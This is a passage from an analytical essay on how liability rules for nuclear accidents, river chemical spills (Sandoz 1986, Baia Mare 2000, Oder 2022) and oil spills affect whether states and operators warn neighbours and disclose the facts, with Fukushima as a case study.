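Raising the compensation amounts took longer. A 1997 amendment to the Vienna Convention requires at least 300 million SDR to be available for each accident, and the state may provide up to half of it. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adopted the same year and in force since April 2015, adds an international fund on top of that amount and reserves half of the fund for victims outside the country of the accident. According to Suttenberg, the fund would come to only about 350 million SDR even if every nuclear state joined.

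The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) describes the latest changes to the Paris Convention and to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money to what the operator pays. Governments agreed on the changes in 2004, but they took effect only on January 1, 2022, partly because insurers hesitated to cover environmental restoration and late injury claims. Operators are now liable for at least 700 million euros. Victims can also recover the cost of preventive measures and some purely economic losses, and they have 30 years to claim for death or injury. The revised Paris Convention has 16 parties, which in 2021 had 105 of the world's 442 operating reactors.

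For other kinds of damage, the limit is still generally ten years from the accident. An operator that hid a release for that long could escape all claims for ruined land. Staying silent offers less protection under the convention on damage by space objects, because its one-year period does not start until the affected state knows, or should know, what happened.

National laws have followed the revised treaties. According to a legal note co-written by Dobson, Britain's cap on operators' liability rose from £140 million to €700 million on the day the treaties took effect, with further increases to come.

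India made a larger change in December 2025 with its SHANTI Act, which replaced a 2010 liability law. According to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), the Act doubles the highest operator cap, for plants above 3.6 gigawatts, from 15 to 30 billion rupees. The central government pays the difference between the operator's cap and an overall limit of 300 million SDR. At late 2025 exchange rates, 30 billion rupees was about four-fifths of that limit. Indian Infrastructure's *DAE issues Draft SHANTI Rules, 2026* reports that draft rules under the Act would require operators to hold insurance or other security.

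The Act also changes who ultimately pays. Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025 key reforms and liability framework* notes that the 2010 law let an operator recover its payments from a supplier of defective equipment, whatever their contract said. Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act* reports that the operator can now do so only if the contract expressly allows it or someone caused the damage intentionally. Suppliers therefore have less reason to hide defects, though operators also have less reason to look for them. Channeling liability to operators has so far done little to shield the Indian government from the cost, because state-owned companies run the country's existing power reactors. That will change only if private operators enter the industry, which is one of the Act's aims.

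### A loss of 10 billion euros

The *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention* (2004), which contains the revised Brussels rules, divides compensation into three layers. Suppose both the host state and a neighboring country are parties, the operator's liability is capped at the minimum, and an accident causes 10 billion euros of damage, 6 billion in the host state and 4 billion in the neighboring country.

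| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €700 million | The operator, through its insurance | €700 million |
| €700 million to €1.2 billion | The host state | €500 million |
| €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion | All the Brussels parties together | €300 million |
| Above €1.5 billion | Nobody, under these rules | €8.5 billion |

The parties divide the third layer 35% by the size of their economies and 65% by the power of their reactors. If the host state has 20% of the parties' combined output and 40% of their reactor power, it contributes 33% of that layer, or 99 million euros. Including the layer it funds alone, it pays 599 million euros in total. A neighbor with 25% of the output and no reactors contributes about 26 million euros toward compensation that partly goes to its own citizens.

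If every victim receives the same share, each gets 15% of their losses. Victims in the neighboring country receive 600 million euros and are left with 3.4 billion in unpaid losses. The host government may then help its own citizens with the rest, but Suttenberg doubts that it would be as generous to foreigners. He thinks the system works well for small and moderate accidents, such as Three Mile Island in 1979, where compensation came to $71 million.

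A higher operator cap would shrink the layer of compensation that the host state pays. Under the 2004 text, the state only fills the gap between the operator's layer and 1.2 billion euros, so its separate layer disappears once the cap reaches that figure. In Suttenberg's example, however, France pays 500 million euros on top of an operator cap of 2 billion.

The caps weaken one reason to give a warning. If a warning reduced the damage from 10 billion to 8 billion euros, every layer would still pay in full, so neither the operator nor the host state would save anything in compensation. In the first section's model, this means that a source that warns pays the whole cap, while a source that keeps silent pays it only if others trace the harm. Without a penalty for silence, warning is never cheaper than keeping silent, and it costs the same only when discovery is certain.

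A liability cap makes a given penalty for silence more effective, much as a compensation fund does in the first section's example, because the source owes less if it warns others but still faces the full penalty if it stays silent and they trace the harm to it. The nuclear conventions cap liability but contain no such penalty.

### Does channeling free the state to speak?

Making the operator pay may make the host state more willing to report a small accident. If the loss stays below 700 million euros and the insurance pays, the state owes nothing under the revised treaties, and the operator's insurer bears most of the cost. But between 700 million and 1.2 billion euros, the state pays every additional euro, so each new claimant prompted by a frank announcement costs the treasury money.

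The revised Paris Convention also requires the state to ensure payment when the operator's insurance is unavailable or insufficient. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* describes the state as "insurer of last resort". If the state owns the plant, it is the operator, so channeling liability to the operator makes the state pay.

The conventions also leave open a claim by one government against another, because each preserves states' rights and obligations under general international law. Suttenberg expects that an affected state could recover its remaining losses this way, though only after years of complicated litigation, and no tribunal has yet decided such a case. In the example above, the neighbor would have reason to try, with 3.4 billion euros in losses still uncompensated. Evidence that inspectors had ignored a cracked weld would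 matter again in such a claim. The conventions therefore protect the plant's home state least in the largest accidents, when people abroad most need a warning.

The Brussels rules include one duty to inform that is tied to the pooled money. The state whose courts handle the claims must tell the other parties about an accident "and its circumstances" as soon as the damage seems likely to exceed the first two layers, and only that state can ask for the third. Reporting can therefore bring in up to 300 million euros, whereas under most liability rules it only leads to having to pay. But the duty applies only once losses seem likely to exceed 1.2 billion euros. Officials will usually know about a release long before they can make that estimate, and farmers need to bring in their cattle in the meantime.

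Even a government with nothing to lose by reporting an accident can report only what it knows, and the operator knows first. Channeling liability to the operator may shift the motive for concealment to it as well. The strength of that motive depends on the liability cap and the operator's insurance. A fully insured operator has little to fear from compensation claims, though it could still lose its plant, license and reputation. An operator with unlimited liability could also lose its other assets.

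No accident covered by the conventions has yet caused large cross-border damage, so none of this reasoning has been tested directly, and the closest case is domestic.

### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The Japanese government declared a nuclear emergency that evening, so other countries did not have to discover the accident from their own instruments, as Sweden had in 1986. Japan belonged to none of the liability conventions at the time, but its law already channeled liability to the operator. As the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was strictly and exclusively liable and, unusually, its liability had no cap.

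According to Suttenberg, TEPCO had paid more than 5.7 trillion yen in compensation by April 2016. That was roughly 45 billion euros at the exchange rate of the time, or thirty times the total that the revised Brussels rules guarantee. At the end of 2023, the Japanese government estimated that compensation would eventually reach 9.2 trillion yen, out of total costs of 23.4 trillion.

TEPCO could not pay such sums alone. Japanese law allows the government to help an operator whose liability exceeds its financial security, if parliament approves. In 2012 the government took control of the company through a 1 trillion yen bailout, and it set aside another 2.4 trillion for compensation. The state therefore ended up owning and financing a private company that the law had made liable without limit.

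No foreign government has claimed compensation. The wind carried most of the fallout out to sea, and monitors in China, Korea and the western United States detected radiation at levels that most experts considered harmless.

Japan announced the accident promptly, but TEPCO was slow to describe how bad it was. The company spoke of "core damage" and avoided the word "meltdown" until May 2011. For years afterward, it said it had lacked a clear definition of the term. In February 2016, after questions from Niigata prefecture, where it wanted to restart another plant, TEPCO admitted that its emergency manual had defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of a reactor's core. Its estimates of the damage had passed that level by March 14, 2011, three days after the tsunami.

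In June 2016, a panel of lawyers hired by TEPCO reported that Masataka Shimizu, the company's president during the accident, had told a vice president not to use the word "meltdown". During a press conference on March 14, 2011, an official passed the vice president a note that attributed the instruction to the prime minister's office. The panel thought the office had probably pressured Shimizu, but it had not interviewed the politicians in charge, who denied doing so. TEPCO's new president apologized and accepted that the company had covered up the meltdown.

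Fear of compensation does not convincingly explain why TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown". The company was liable for all the radiation damage, without limit and whether or not it was at fault, so using the word would not have changed what it owed. The state's later ownership cannot explain the avoidance either, because the bailout came a year after TEPCO had accepted the word. Shimizu may have worried about panic, or about the company's standing with the government and investors.

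If the prime minister's office did intervene, a government that was not legally liable still wanted to control how the accident was described. If it didn't, the operator concealed the meltdown on its own. Either way, channeling liability to the operator did not produce a frank account. The case is weaker evidence about cross-border warnings, since other governments knew about the accident from the first day and could assume the worst. But their experts would have had a firmer basis for advising their citizens in Japan if TEPCO had released its estimates.

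### The 2006 principles: the nuclear model for other dangerous activities

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) apply much of the nuclear model to any lawful activity that risks significant physical harm abroad. They complement the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention by setting out who should pay when an accident happens anyway.

Under Principle 4, the central rule, each state should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for foreign victims of activities on its territory. The state should make the operator, or another suitable party, liable without proof of fault, and require it to hold insurance or similar security. In appropriate cases, the state should also require the industry to set up a national fund. If these measures don't provide enough compensation, the state should ensure that more money is available.

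According to the Commission's commentary, a state must ensure that victims can get compensation but does not necessarily have to pay any itself. Compensation can be "adequate" without being full, as long as it is neither arbitrary nor grossly out of proportion to the damage. The Commission accepts caps on liability but warns that a low cap could become a license to pollute.

In its commentary, the Commission justifies strict liability partly on the ground that hazardous industries closely guard information about their risks, and victims could hardly prove carelessness without it. If victims don't have to prove carelessness, an operator gains less by hiding that information. But the Commission also notes that most liability regimes remove the cap on liability when the operator was at fault. Under such a regime, a careless operator still has a reason to hide the cause of an accident, because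 revealing it could make its liability unlimited.

Under Principle 5, the source state must promptly notify every state that an accident has affected or is likely to affect, and explain the possible effects. According to the commentary, the notice should include precautions that people can take. The Commission also expects the state to obtain all available facts from the operator first. This helps with a gap in the 2001 articles, under which the duty to notify begins when the state learns of the emergency. A ministry that never asks the plant what happened would struggle to show that it had taken due care. However, the commentary requires notice only as soon as practicable and recognizes that a state may not have all the facts at once, which allows for some delay.

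The UN General Assembly's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006, annexed to resolution 61/36) do not protect whoever gives the warning. Under Principle 6, states should guarantee access to information relevant to compensation claims. This is fair to victims, who need evidence of causation even under strict liability, but it means facts a state collects for a warning may later support a lawsuit.

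The Commission found that governments accept state liability "essentially" only for activities in outer space. A state can still face claims for breach of an international obligation. The principles assume that the source state has met its duties of prevention, and according to the commentary, making the operator primarily liable does not absolve the state of those duties. A government that failed to supervise a plant can therefore face such a claim, as it can under the nuclear conventions.

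Governments disagreed about how much the state should pay. The United Nations' *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2005) covers the debate on an earlier draft in the General Assembly's legal committee. Some delegations wanted a more decisive role for the state because the state, not the operator, is the main subject of international law. Others replied that private companies carry out most of these activities, and objected to any hint that the state must pay what the operator cannot. They pointed out that state funding was exceptional and mainly confined to nuclear accidents. Several delegations also thought strict liability for every kind of significant damage was too sweeping.

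The United Nations' *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2007) shows a similar division over the final text. Some delegations wanted the source state to contribute more when an operator could not pay, or when the state had failed to prevent harm from an activity it had authorized. Others preferred the weaker obligation because the activities were lawful. One proposal was an international fund modeled on those for oil spills and nuclear accidents, since few developing countries had industry-wide funds. Another was to make a hazardous company's home country help pay if the company had moved its operations to a developing country.

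Governments also argued over Principle 5, which some considered too prescriptive for a declaration. It uses the firmer "shall" for a state's duty to notify its neighbors, while Principle 4 uses "should" for arranging compensation. The principles are all non-binding, a form the Commission chose so that countries would not have to harmonize their legal systems. Several governments supported that choice because they saw the text as new ideas and did not want courts to read it as existing law. The Commission took no position on which of the principles were already customary law. Outside the fields that have their own treaties, a victim abroad therefore still depends on the source state's national law, or on proof that the state broke an obligation.

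## River spills: Sandoz in 1986 and Baia Mare in 2000

Six months after Chernobyl, a chemical warehouse burned down near Basel, and the firefighters' water washed about 30 tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine. In January 2000 a dam failed at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, in northern Romania, and cyanide flowed through Hungary and Yugoslavia into the Danube. Both rivers already had international alarm systems.

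The two spills help distinguish two kinds of candor. One is raising the alarm, which only requires telling people downstream that something dangerous is coming. The other is being honest afterward about what escaped, why, and how much harm it did. People can die if the alarm is late, but the later account usually matters more for compensation.

### The duty to warn on a shared river

In 1976, ten years before the Sandoz fire, the Rhine countries agreed to a convention on chemical pollution. It required a government that learned of a dangerous accident to inform the river's international commission and the countries at risk without delay, but it had no rules on compensation.

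The UN Watercourses Convention, a global treaty on shared rivers that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1997 and that came into force in 2014, contains a duty to warn like the one in Article 17 of the 2001 articles on prevention. According to a guide to the convention's *Article 28*, the source state must warn even countries that do not share the river if the harm could reach them, for example when a river carries a chemical spill out to sea. It must also take all practicable measures to reduce the damage and, where necessary, prepare emergency plans with its neighbors. The lack of working plans delayed the alarm at Basel.

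### The fire at Schweizerhalle

The warehouse belonged to the chemical company Sandoz and stood in Schweizerhalle, an industrial area just upstream of Basel. *The Rhine red, the fish dead* (Giger, 2009) traces the fire to workers who shrink-wrapped a pigment with a blowtorch on October 31, 1986 and did not notice it had begun to smolder. Someone discovered the blaze shortly after midnight. The building held about 1,250 tonnes of agricultural chemicals, but Sandoz had built it to store machinery, and it lacked adequate smoke detectors and sprinklers.

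The fire services could have let the warehouse burn out while they protected the buildings around it. But a neighboring warehouse contained phosgene, a highly poisonous gas, so they put the fire out as fast as they could. Between 10,000 and 15,000 cubic meters of contaminated water ran into the Rhine, mostly through a drain meant for clean cooling water, and a dye in the water turned the river red.

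*The Rhine* (2016), a chronology by the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (IKSR), reports that fish died along more than 400 kilometers of the river. A spokesman for the German state of Baden-Württemberg counted about 150,000 dead eels within four days. Waterworks stopped taking water from the river between November 9 and 18, trucks supplied a town of 25,000 people, and breweries in Düsseldorf suspended production. According to Giger, the animals on the riverbed recovered within months, although a German professor quoted in Time's *A Proud River Runs Red* had said the Rhine would be dead for years. Giger adds that the fire might have done more damage if pollution and engineering works had not already driven most sensitive species out of the river.

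### A late alarm on the Rhine

Sirens woke people in Basel that night. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment acknowledges in *Schweizerhalle* (2016) that nobody tried to alert people across the border in southern Baden and Alsace. Commuters from those areas learned of the fire when customs officers in gas masks told them to go home.

The river alarm was even slower. Walter Wallmann, the West German environment minister, said the Swiss authorities had assured his government during the day after the fire that there was no cause for concern. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europeans lambaste Swiss handling of Rhine spill*, the West Germans raised the alarm themselves as the chemicals moved downstream, and the Swiss issued their own warning only on the evening of the second day, which would be roughly 40 hours after the fire began. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reports that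 the Swiss admitted a delay of up to 24 hours and blamed a misunderstanding. Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, writes that the two countries exchanged no information at all, which is hard to reconcile with Wallmann's complaint about false reassurance.

There is good evidence of confusion. Wallmann said that Basel's alarm center had changed its telex number two days before the fire without telling anyone. In *Toxic Chemicals*, Tolba (1987), who headed the UN Environment Programme, adds that the countries' alarm systems were incompatible and that Swiss officials did not immediately know whom to contact in France and West Germany. Officials would also have had little hope of hiding the spill, because the river was red and the smoke had drifted over a city on the border of three countries. If victims claimed compensation, Sandoz was the obvious party to pay.

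The delay probably did less harm than it might have on a faster or smaller river. The chemicals took more than a week to reach the Netherlands. Jackson reported in *Dutch attempt to divert Rhine pollution disaster* that engineers there had time to set up a crisis center and try to steer the contaminated water along the quickest route to the sea. Baden-Württemberg, which had the least time, did not take drinking water from the Rhine. An earlier alarm might still have saved some fish. Other authorities closed locks and floodgates, and Giger notes that canals and tributaries sheltered animals that later repopulated the river.

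### What Sandoz disclosed, and when

On the night of the fire, Sandoz assured officials that the chemicals in the warehouse were mostly harmless. The crisis team doubted this and sent a police patrol to a nearby forest to check on the birds, which were singing as usual. The company also attributed the color of the Rhine to a harmless red dye. This was correct but incomplete, because Sandoz used the dye to mark highly toxic mercury compounds.

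The company was more open two days after the fire, when it sent a telex to the waterworks between Basel and Rotterdam, listing eight toxic chemicals and urging them to check for pollution (Stars and Stripes, 1986). Basel's environmental office was by then reporting an immense fish kill, while Gerhard Weiser, the environment minister of Baden-Württemberg, on the affected side of the border, said that samples showed "absolutely minimal" effects.

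Sandoz held its first press conference on November 13 and admitted that it had underestimated the risk of storing the chemicals. On November 18 it disclosed that the warehouse had also contained about 1.9 tonnes of endosulfan, an insecticide. This delay was the most damaging to efforts to establish what had killed the eels. Giger writes that, based on the available data, endosulfan was the only substance in the warehouse that was acutely toxic to fish at the concentrations in the stretch of river where eels died. But nobody had measured endosulfan in the river. Chemists mostly detect the substances they test for, and by the time Sandoz disclosed the endosulfan, the contaminated water had passed.

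Sandoz may not have known what it had lost, since it kept poor stock records and had to correct its published lists several times. It also later volunteered the information about the endosulfan, which would be odd if it had been hiding it because it expected claims. Its reassurances on the first night are harder to excuse, because if it did not know what was in its warehouse, it could not know that the contents were harmless.

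Within two weeks of the fire, chemists found atrazine, a herbicide that Sandoz had not stored in the warehouse. About 0.4 tonnes of it had come from an accident next door at Ciba-Geigy, which had not reported the incident as regulations required. Some people suspected that Ciba-Geigy had used the fire as cover to get rid of the waste, but Giger rules this out because the discharge had begun before the fire. Without the fire, the spill might have gone unnoticed. In the first section's model, the chance of discovery was close to 1 for Sandoz and much lower for Ciba-Geigy, and only Ciba-Geigy kept completely quiet. Two companies are too few to prove that a lower chance of discovery leads to silence, and the motive could have been regulation or reputation as easily as compensation.

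### Forty-three million francs and no claim against Switzerland

The journalist Susanne Schanda reports that Sandoz paid about 43 million Swiss francs (a little under $30 million at 1987 exchange rates) in damages in Switzerland, France, Germany and the Netherlands. It also gave 10 million francs to a fund for research on the Rhine. According to Swissinfo's *Chemical disaster still burns in Swiss memory* (2016), the only people who faced charges were two firefighters.

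None of the downstream states brought a claim against Switzerland, although they had a better case than the countries harmed by Chernobyl. A treaty required Switzerland to warn them without delay, but it warned them late. They could also have argued that Swiss inspectors had not shown due diligence. Wallmann said the warehouse had a license only for machinery, and Green politicians released an insurer's 1981 report on the building.

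The most practical reason for the downstream states not to claim against Switzerland was that Sandoz, a solvent company, was paying. A claim would also have met the same problems of consent and causation as one over Chernobyl. France and Germany also had pollution of their own to consider. French potash mines had been discharging salt into the Rhine for decades, and the German company BASF spilled herbicide into it later the same month. The Netherlands, at the bottom of the river, could have used a precedent against Switzerland to claim against both countries.

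Private claims were already an established alternative. In 1976 the European Court of Justice had allowed Dutch growers to sue the French mines in the Netherlands, where the salt damaged their crops. García Elorrio (2012), in *La privatización de las reclamaciones internacionales por daño transfronterizo ambiental*, sees an emerging shift on the Rhine from disputes between states to private claims, and links it to governments' opposition to being held strictly liable.

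This arrangement gave the Swiss government little financial reason to hide anything after the first week. Sandoz still had one, but it also had large plants on the river and intended to stay there. One of its directors, Hans Winkler, even appeared in public and let protesters throw dead fish at him.

### Reforms on the Rhine

Ministers from the Rhine countries met within two weeks of the fire. In 1987 they adopted a program to clean up the river, and in 1988 they agreed on measures for storing chemicals, catching firefighting water and improving the alarm centers. Switzerland's Major Accidents Ordinance of 1991 required companies to assess their own risks and keep inventories. An inventory would have shortened the argument over endosulfan.

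Seven main centers now pass warnings down the Rhine. Each alerts the centers downstream, local authorities and water suppliers, and a computer model predicts when the pollution will arrive. IKSR's *Internationaler Warn- und Alarmplan Rhein (IWAP)* (2019) describes a web-based system with email, fax and telephone as other channels, so warnings no longer depend on anyone having the right telex number.

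The alarm plan serves both to warn people and to establish who is to blame. An earlier German version, also from IKSR, lists finding the cause and identifying the polluter among its purposes, alongside protecting people from danger. A company that reports a spill therefore starts an investigation of itself. If fear of claims were the main obstacle to reporting, this should have discouraged companies, but Giger finds that the company responsible now generally reports an accidental release itself. Alerts fell from almost 60 a year in the late 1980s to about 15, which he attributes to better prevention.

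Better monitoring may explain why companies report despite the risk. Since the early 1990s, Switzerland and Baden-Württemberg have jointly run a station just below Basel that regularly checks for some 240 substances. In 2006 it detected a spill of 4.5 tonnes of dimethylaniline, a toxic chemical, that the company responsible had not known about. Investigators rarely trace an oil spill on the Rhine to the ship that caused it, however, and Giger does not describe ships' crews as reporting their own spills.

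### The dam at Baia Mare

The Baia Mare spill came from a plant owned by Aurul, a company that used cyanide to recover gold and silver from old mining waste. An Australian company, Esmeralda Exploration, owned half of Aurul, and Romania, the source state, owned the other half through its mining company, Remin.

On January 30, 2000, after heavy snow, rain and a thaw, water overflowed the dam that held the plant's waste and washed away a stretch about 25 meters long. UNEP/OCHA's *Cyanide Spill at Baia Mare Romania* (2000), the report of a United Nations mission, puts the release at about 100,000 cubic meters. Hungary's Ministry for Environment's *Preliminary evaluation of the cyanide pollution in the rivers Szamos and Tisza* (2000) estimates that it carried 100 to 120 tonnes of cyanide, while Stava 1985's *The Baia Mare tailings dam failure, 2000* gives 50 to 100 tonnes. Together, the mission's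 report and the ministry's record document the warning almost hour by hour.

| Date and time | Event | Hours after the dam failed |
|---|---|---|
| January 30, 10 p.m. | The dam fails | 0 |
| January 30, 11 p.m. | Aurul tells the local environmental agency of "incidents" | 1 |
| January 31, 6:20 p.m. | A Romanian water authority sends Hungary the first written notice | 20 |
| January 31, 8:55 p.m. | Bucharest sends the formal alarm through the Danube warning system | 23 |
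| February 1, about 4 p.m. | The cyanide crosses into Hungary | 42 |
| February 8, 6 p.m. | It reaches the city of Szolnok | 212 |

The operator reported the spill within an hour. It took another nineteen hours to warn Hungary, and about ten of those passed before the environmental agency told the local water authority, which suggests that the delay came more from bureaucracy than from calculation. The Danube system for warning neighbors quickly was slower than the regional officials who wrote directly to their counterparts. Hungary still had almost 22 hours before the cyanide arrived, and the first notice it received included a measured concentration. The Hungarian ministry, which had good reason to complain, wrote that the Romanian authorities had kept it continuously informed.

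Hungary used the time to sample the water and prepare. In Szolnok, which takes its drinking water from the Tisza, the waterworks closed its intake for 11 hours on February 9, and people drank water from wells and plastic bags. The warning could not save the fish. At the border, the cyanide concentration was more than 300 times the level at which Hungary classified water as heavily polluted. Almost all the plankton in the Szamos and the upper Tisza died. Schwabach's *From Schweizerhalle to Baia Mare* reports that workers in Hungary and Yugoslavia had pulled out more than 100 tonnes of dead fish by February 19. Hungary later estimated the total at over 1,000 tonnes.

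### The argument over the dead fish

By February 10 Hungary was demanding compensation. At about the same time, Esmeralda's chairman, Brett Montgomery, said the Hungarian government had "grossly exaggerated" the damage. He suggested that a natural increase in the river's salt or sediment might have killed the fish, and spoke of a conspiracy against the company. A spokesman for Hungary's foreign ministry answered that there was a five-kilometer carpet of dead fish on the river.

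Concern about liability is much easier to see in Montgomery's public statements than in the first alarm. He argued that Esmeralda was not liable because the site belonged to Aurul, which he said had extensive insurance. He also insisted that water had flowed over the dam and that the structure had not failed. The United Nations mission found that the dam had overflowed and then failed, but the distinction could matter in court. Many liability laws excuse an operator when an exceptional natural event causes the damage, so the operator would have a better defense if the spill were blamed on a flood rather than a weak dam.

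Esmeralda's chairman had the company's share price at stake as well as compensation. The price had fallen to 20 Australian cents by the time the stock exchange suspended trading on February 10, and a chairman in that position would want to play down a disaster even if no foreign victim could sue. His statements fit both motives, which are closely related because investors were presumably worried about claims too.

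Romania took the opposite approach and blamed the plant. Virgil Diaconu, a deputy environment minister, said officials had repeatedly warned it in writing over the previous year. His statement distanced the government from the operator, but it also revealed that the government had known of a danger and let the plant keep running. Hungary could have used the statement as evidence that Romania had not exercised due diligence. Diaconu apparently thought the immediate political benefit was worth the legal risk, or he did not consider the risk at all.

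Denial also made the affected states spend more on proof. Hungary's laboratories took more than 500 samples in 11 days and brought in a Dutch expert to check their methods. The United Nations sent 16 experts from seven countries, partly to investigate why the authorities' measurements might differ. When another Romanian mine spilled heavy metals in March, Hungary immediately asked for independent sampling (OCHA, 2000). The Trail Smelter tribunal had refused to reimburse spending of this kind.

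### Hungary's claim and the Romanian family's case

Hungary initially said it would seek compensation from Romania and Esmeralda. It ruled out a claim against Australia because the Australian state had no part in the mine. In practice, it demanded compensation from the mine's operator, Aurul, and then sued it for more than $100 million, according to ReliefWeb's *Romania*.

Esmeralda went into voluntary administration in March 2000, within two months of the spill. Aurul continued under a new name, Transgold. A Budapest court held it liable in 2006, but the company became insolvent and Hungary apparently never collected its damages. Romania had fined Aurul the equivalent of about US$825. Hungary did not sue Romania in an international court. Both countries were trying to join the European Union, and six weeks after the accident they had signed an agreement on preventing pollution, which may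 have made a lawsuit less attractive.

A company with few assets has little to lose from a larger bill. For example, a company with $10 million in assets that owes $100 million would still lose everything if a frank admission reduced the damage to $80 million, but a successful denial might save it. Sandoz, by contrast, could pay and wanted to stay in business on the Rhine, and it admitted a mistake within two weeks.

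The one international judgment against Romania over Baia Mare concerned its own residents. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a father and son who lived near the plant complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the cyanide process endangered them and had worsened the son's asthma. The Court found that Romania had violated their right to respect for private and family life. The authorities had failed to assess the risks properly before the plant opened, to give the public the studies behind its permit, and to inform people adequately after the accident.

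The Court awarded the Tătars their legal costs but no damages, since they had not proved that the cyanide caused or aggravated the illness. Romania lost the case because it had failed to investigate the risks and inform people about them, but it paid almost nothing. Under the judgment, governments have to study and publish risks, but they face little financial penalty if they don't.

### The Kiev Protocol

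The spill at Baia Mare led European governments to negotiate a treaty on who pays for industrial accidents on shared rivers. They adopted it, the Kiev Protocol, in May 2003. It makes the operator strictly liable for injury, property damage, income lost from the use of the river, and the cost of responding to the accident and restoring the environment. Operators must hold insurance or similar security, up to a limit that depends on how dangerous the activity is. Victims can sue in the country where the damage occurs, so a Hungarian fisherman would not have to sue in Romania.

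For Hungary in 2000, the most valuable part of the protocol would have been the insurance. The protocol would have helped less against arguments like Montgomery's, because an operator can escape strict liability if it took appropriate safety measures and an exceptional, irresistible natural event caused the damage. The protocol also adds unlimited liability for negligence. Together, these rules would give an operator whose own mistakes caused a spill a strong reason to blame the weather. The source state pays nothing under the protocol, so it would have less reason to delay an alarm, although the experience on both rivers suggests that money seldom caused the delays.

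The protocol has never come into force. It needs 16 ratifications, and although more than 20 states signed it, only Hungary has ratified it. One reason is that the European Union adopted its own directive on environmental liability in 2004. Many signatories were EU members or about to join, and they were unsure how the two sets of rules would fit together. The directive makes operators pay to prevent and repair environmental damage but does not compensate people for injury or lost income, so it does not replace the protocol. Governments also worried that companies might not be able to get the required insurance. In addition, an upstream country that ratifies the protocol imposes new costs on its industry mainly to benefit its neighbors. Hungary, which receives most of its river water from abroad, had more to gain than almost any other country.

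### The Oder in 2022

In the summer of 2022, about 360 tonnes of fish died in the Oder, which rises in the Czech Republic and forms part of the border between Poland and Germany. People in Poland were finding large numbers of dead fish by late July, but the German state of Brandenburg learned of the problem around August 9, from dead fish and its own monitoring station. German officials complained that the international river commission's alarm plan had not worked. Poland's prime minister said he too had heard late, and he dismissed the heads of the national water authority and the environmental inspectorate. Scientists in both countries identified a toxic alga that grows in salty water. The German experts emphasized salt from industry, while Polish ministers put more weight on heat and low water, which placed less blame on the country's mines. As on the Rhine and the Tisza, fear of blame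 seems to explain the dispute over the cause better than it explains the late alarm, because at the time of the delay Polish officials did not know what was killing the fish and had no obvious polluter to protect.

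## Oil spills: a fund that pays without a finding of blame

On March 18, 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly with about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil on board. The oil spread to beaches in Cornwall, Guernsey and Brittany. Nobody could have concealed the accident, because the ship grounded in daylight within sight of a lightship. Finding someone to pay was difficult because the ship flew the Liberian flag, a company in Bermuda owned it, and an American oil company was leasing it. Britain and France had a sister ship seized in port, and in 1969 they settled for a total of £3 million.

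Governments responded with two treaties. The 1969 Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's owner strictly liable for oil pollution, requires insurance, and caps the owner's liability. The 1971 Fund Convention created an international fund to compensate for damage the owner does not cover, financed by companies that receive oil by sea. According to *Compensation Regime Developments* (Jacobsson, 2006), the treaties came into force in 1975 and 1978 respectively. Governments revised both in 1992 and added an optional third layer of compensation in 2003.

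### Who pays how much

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) are the two intergovernmental organizations in London that manage the pooled money. Their *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) contains the current treaty texts. The limits are in SDR, as in the nuclear conventions.

| Layer | Who pays | Most that victims of one spill can receive, including the rows above |
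|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The registered owner, through its insurer | 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, rising with size to 89.77 million |
| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil a year by sea | 203 million SDR |
| Supplementary Fund | Companies of the same kind, in the states that have joined it | 750 million SDR |

The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 123 members of the 1992 Fund and 34 of the Supplementary Fund. Since 1978 the IOPC Funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents and paid £823 million in compensation. No spill has yet needed the Supplementary Fund.

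Victims apply to the insurer or the Fund, which often open a joint local office. According to IOPC Funds' *Compensation and Claims Management* (2025), claimants should be able to show that they have already suffered a loss, that oil from the spill caused it, and how much they lost. Cleanup costs must also be reasonable. Claimants do not have to explain how the accident happened. They must sue within three years of the damage and within six years of the incident. The procedure can handle many thousands of small claims. In 2023 the *Princess Empress*, a tanker of only 508 tons, sank in the Philippines. The local office registered 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry, and claimants had received a payment on 36,873 of them by the end of 2025.

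### A spill in Singapore that reached Malaysia

On June 14, 2024, a dredger collided with the *Marine Honour*, a small tanker at a terminal in Singapore, and about 400 cubic meters of fuel oil escaped. Some of it reached the Malaysian coast. The terminal was in operation, so no one could realistically have concealed the collision.

By the end of 2025, claimants had asked for about 73 million Singapore dollars, and the Fund had paid 30.4 million. The *Marine Honour* measures 4,709 tons, so its owner's liability is limited to 4.51 million SDR, or about 8 million Singapore dollars. If the Fund accepted every claim in full, the owner's insurer would pay 8 million and the Fund 65 million, far below its ceiling of roughly 360 million. The total paid will probably be lower, because assessors have approved only part of what they have examined.

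The money for this comes from a £15 million levy that the Fund's members approved in November 2025. Members received about 1.4 billion tonnes of contributing oil in 2024, so the levy works out to about a penny a tonne. A refiner that imported 10 million tonnes would pay about £105,000.

The claimants include 137 Malaysian fishers, who asked for about $150,000 between them. They can claim in their own names, whereas under the convention on space objects their government would have had to claim for them. But the Fund's experts didn't begin interviewing them until December 2025, eighteen months after the spill.

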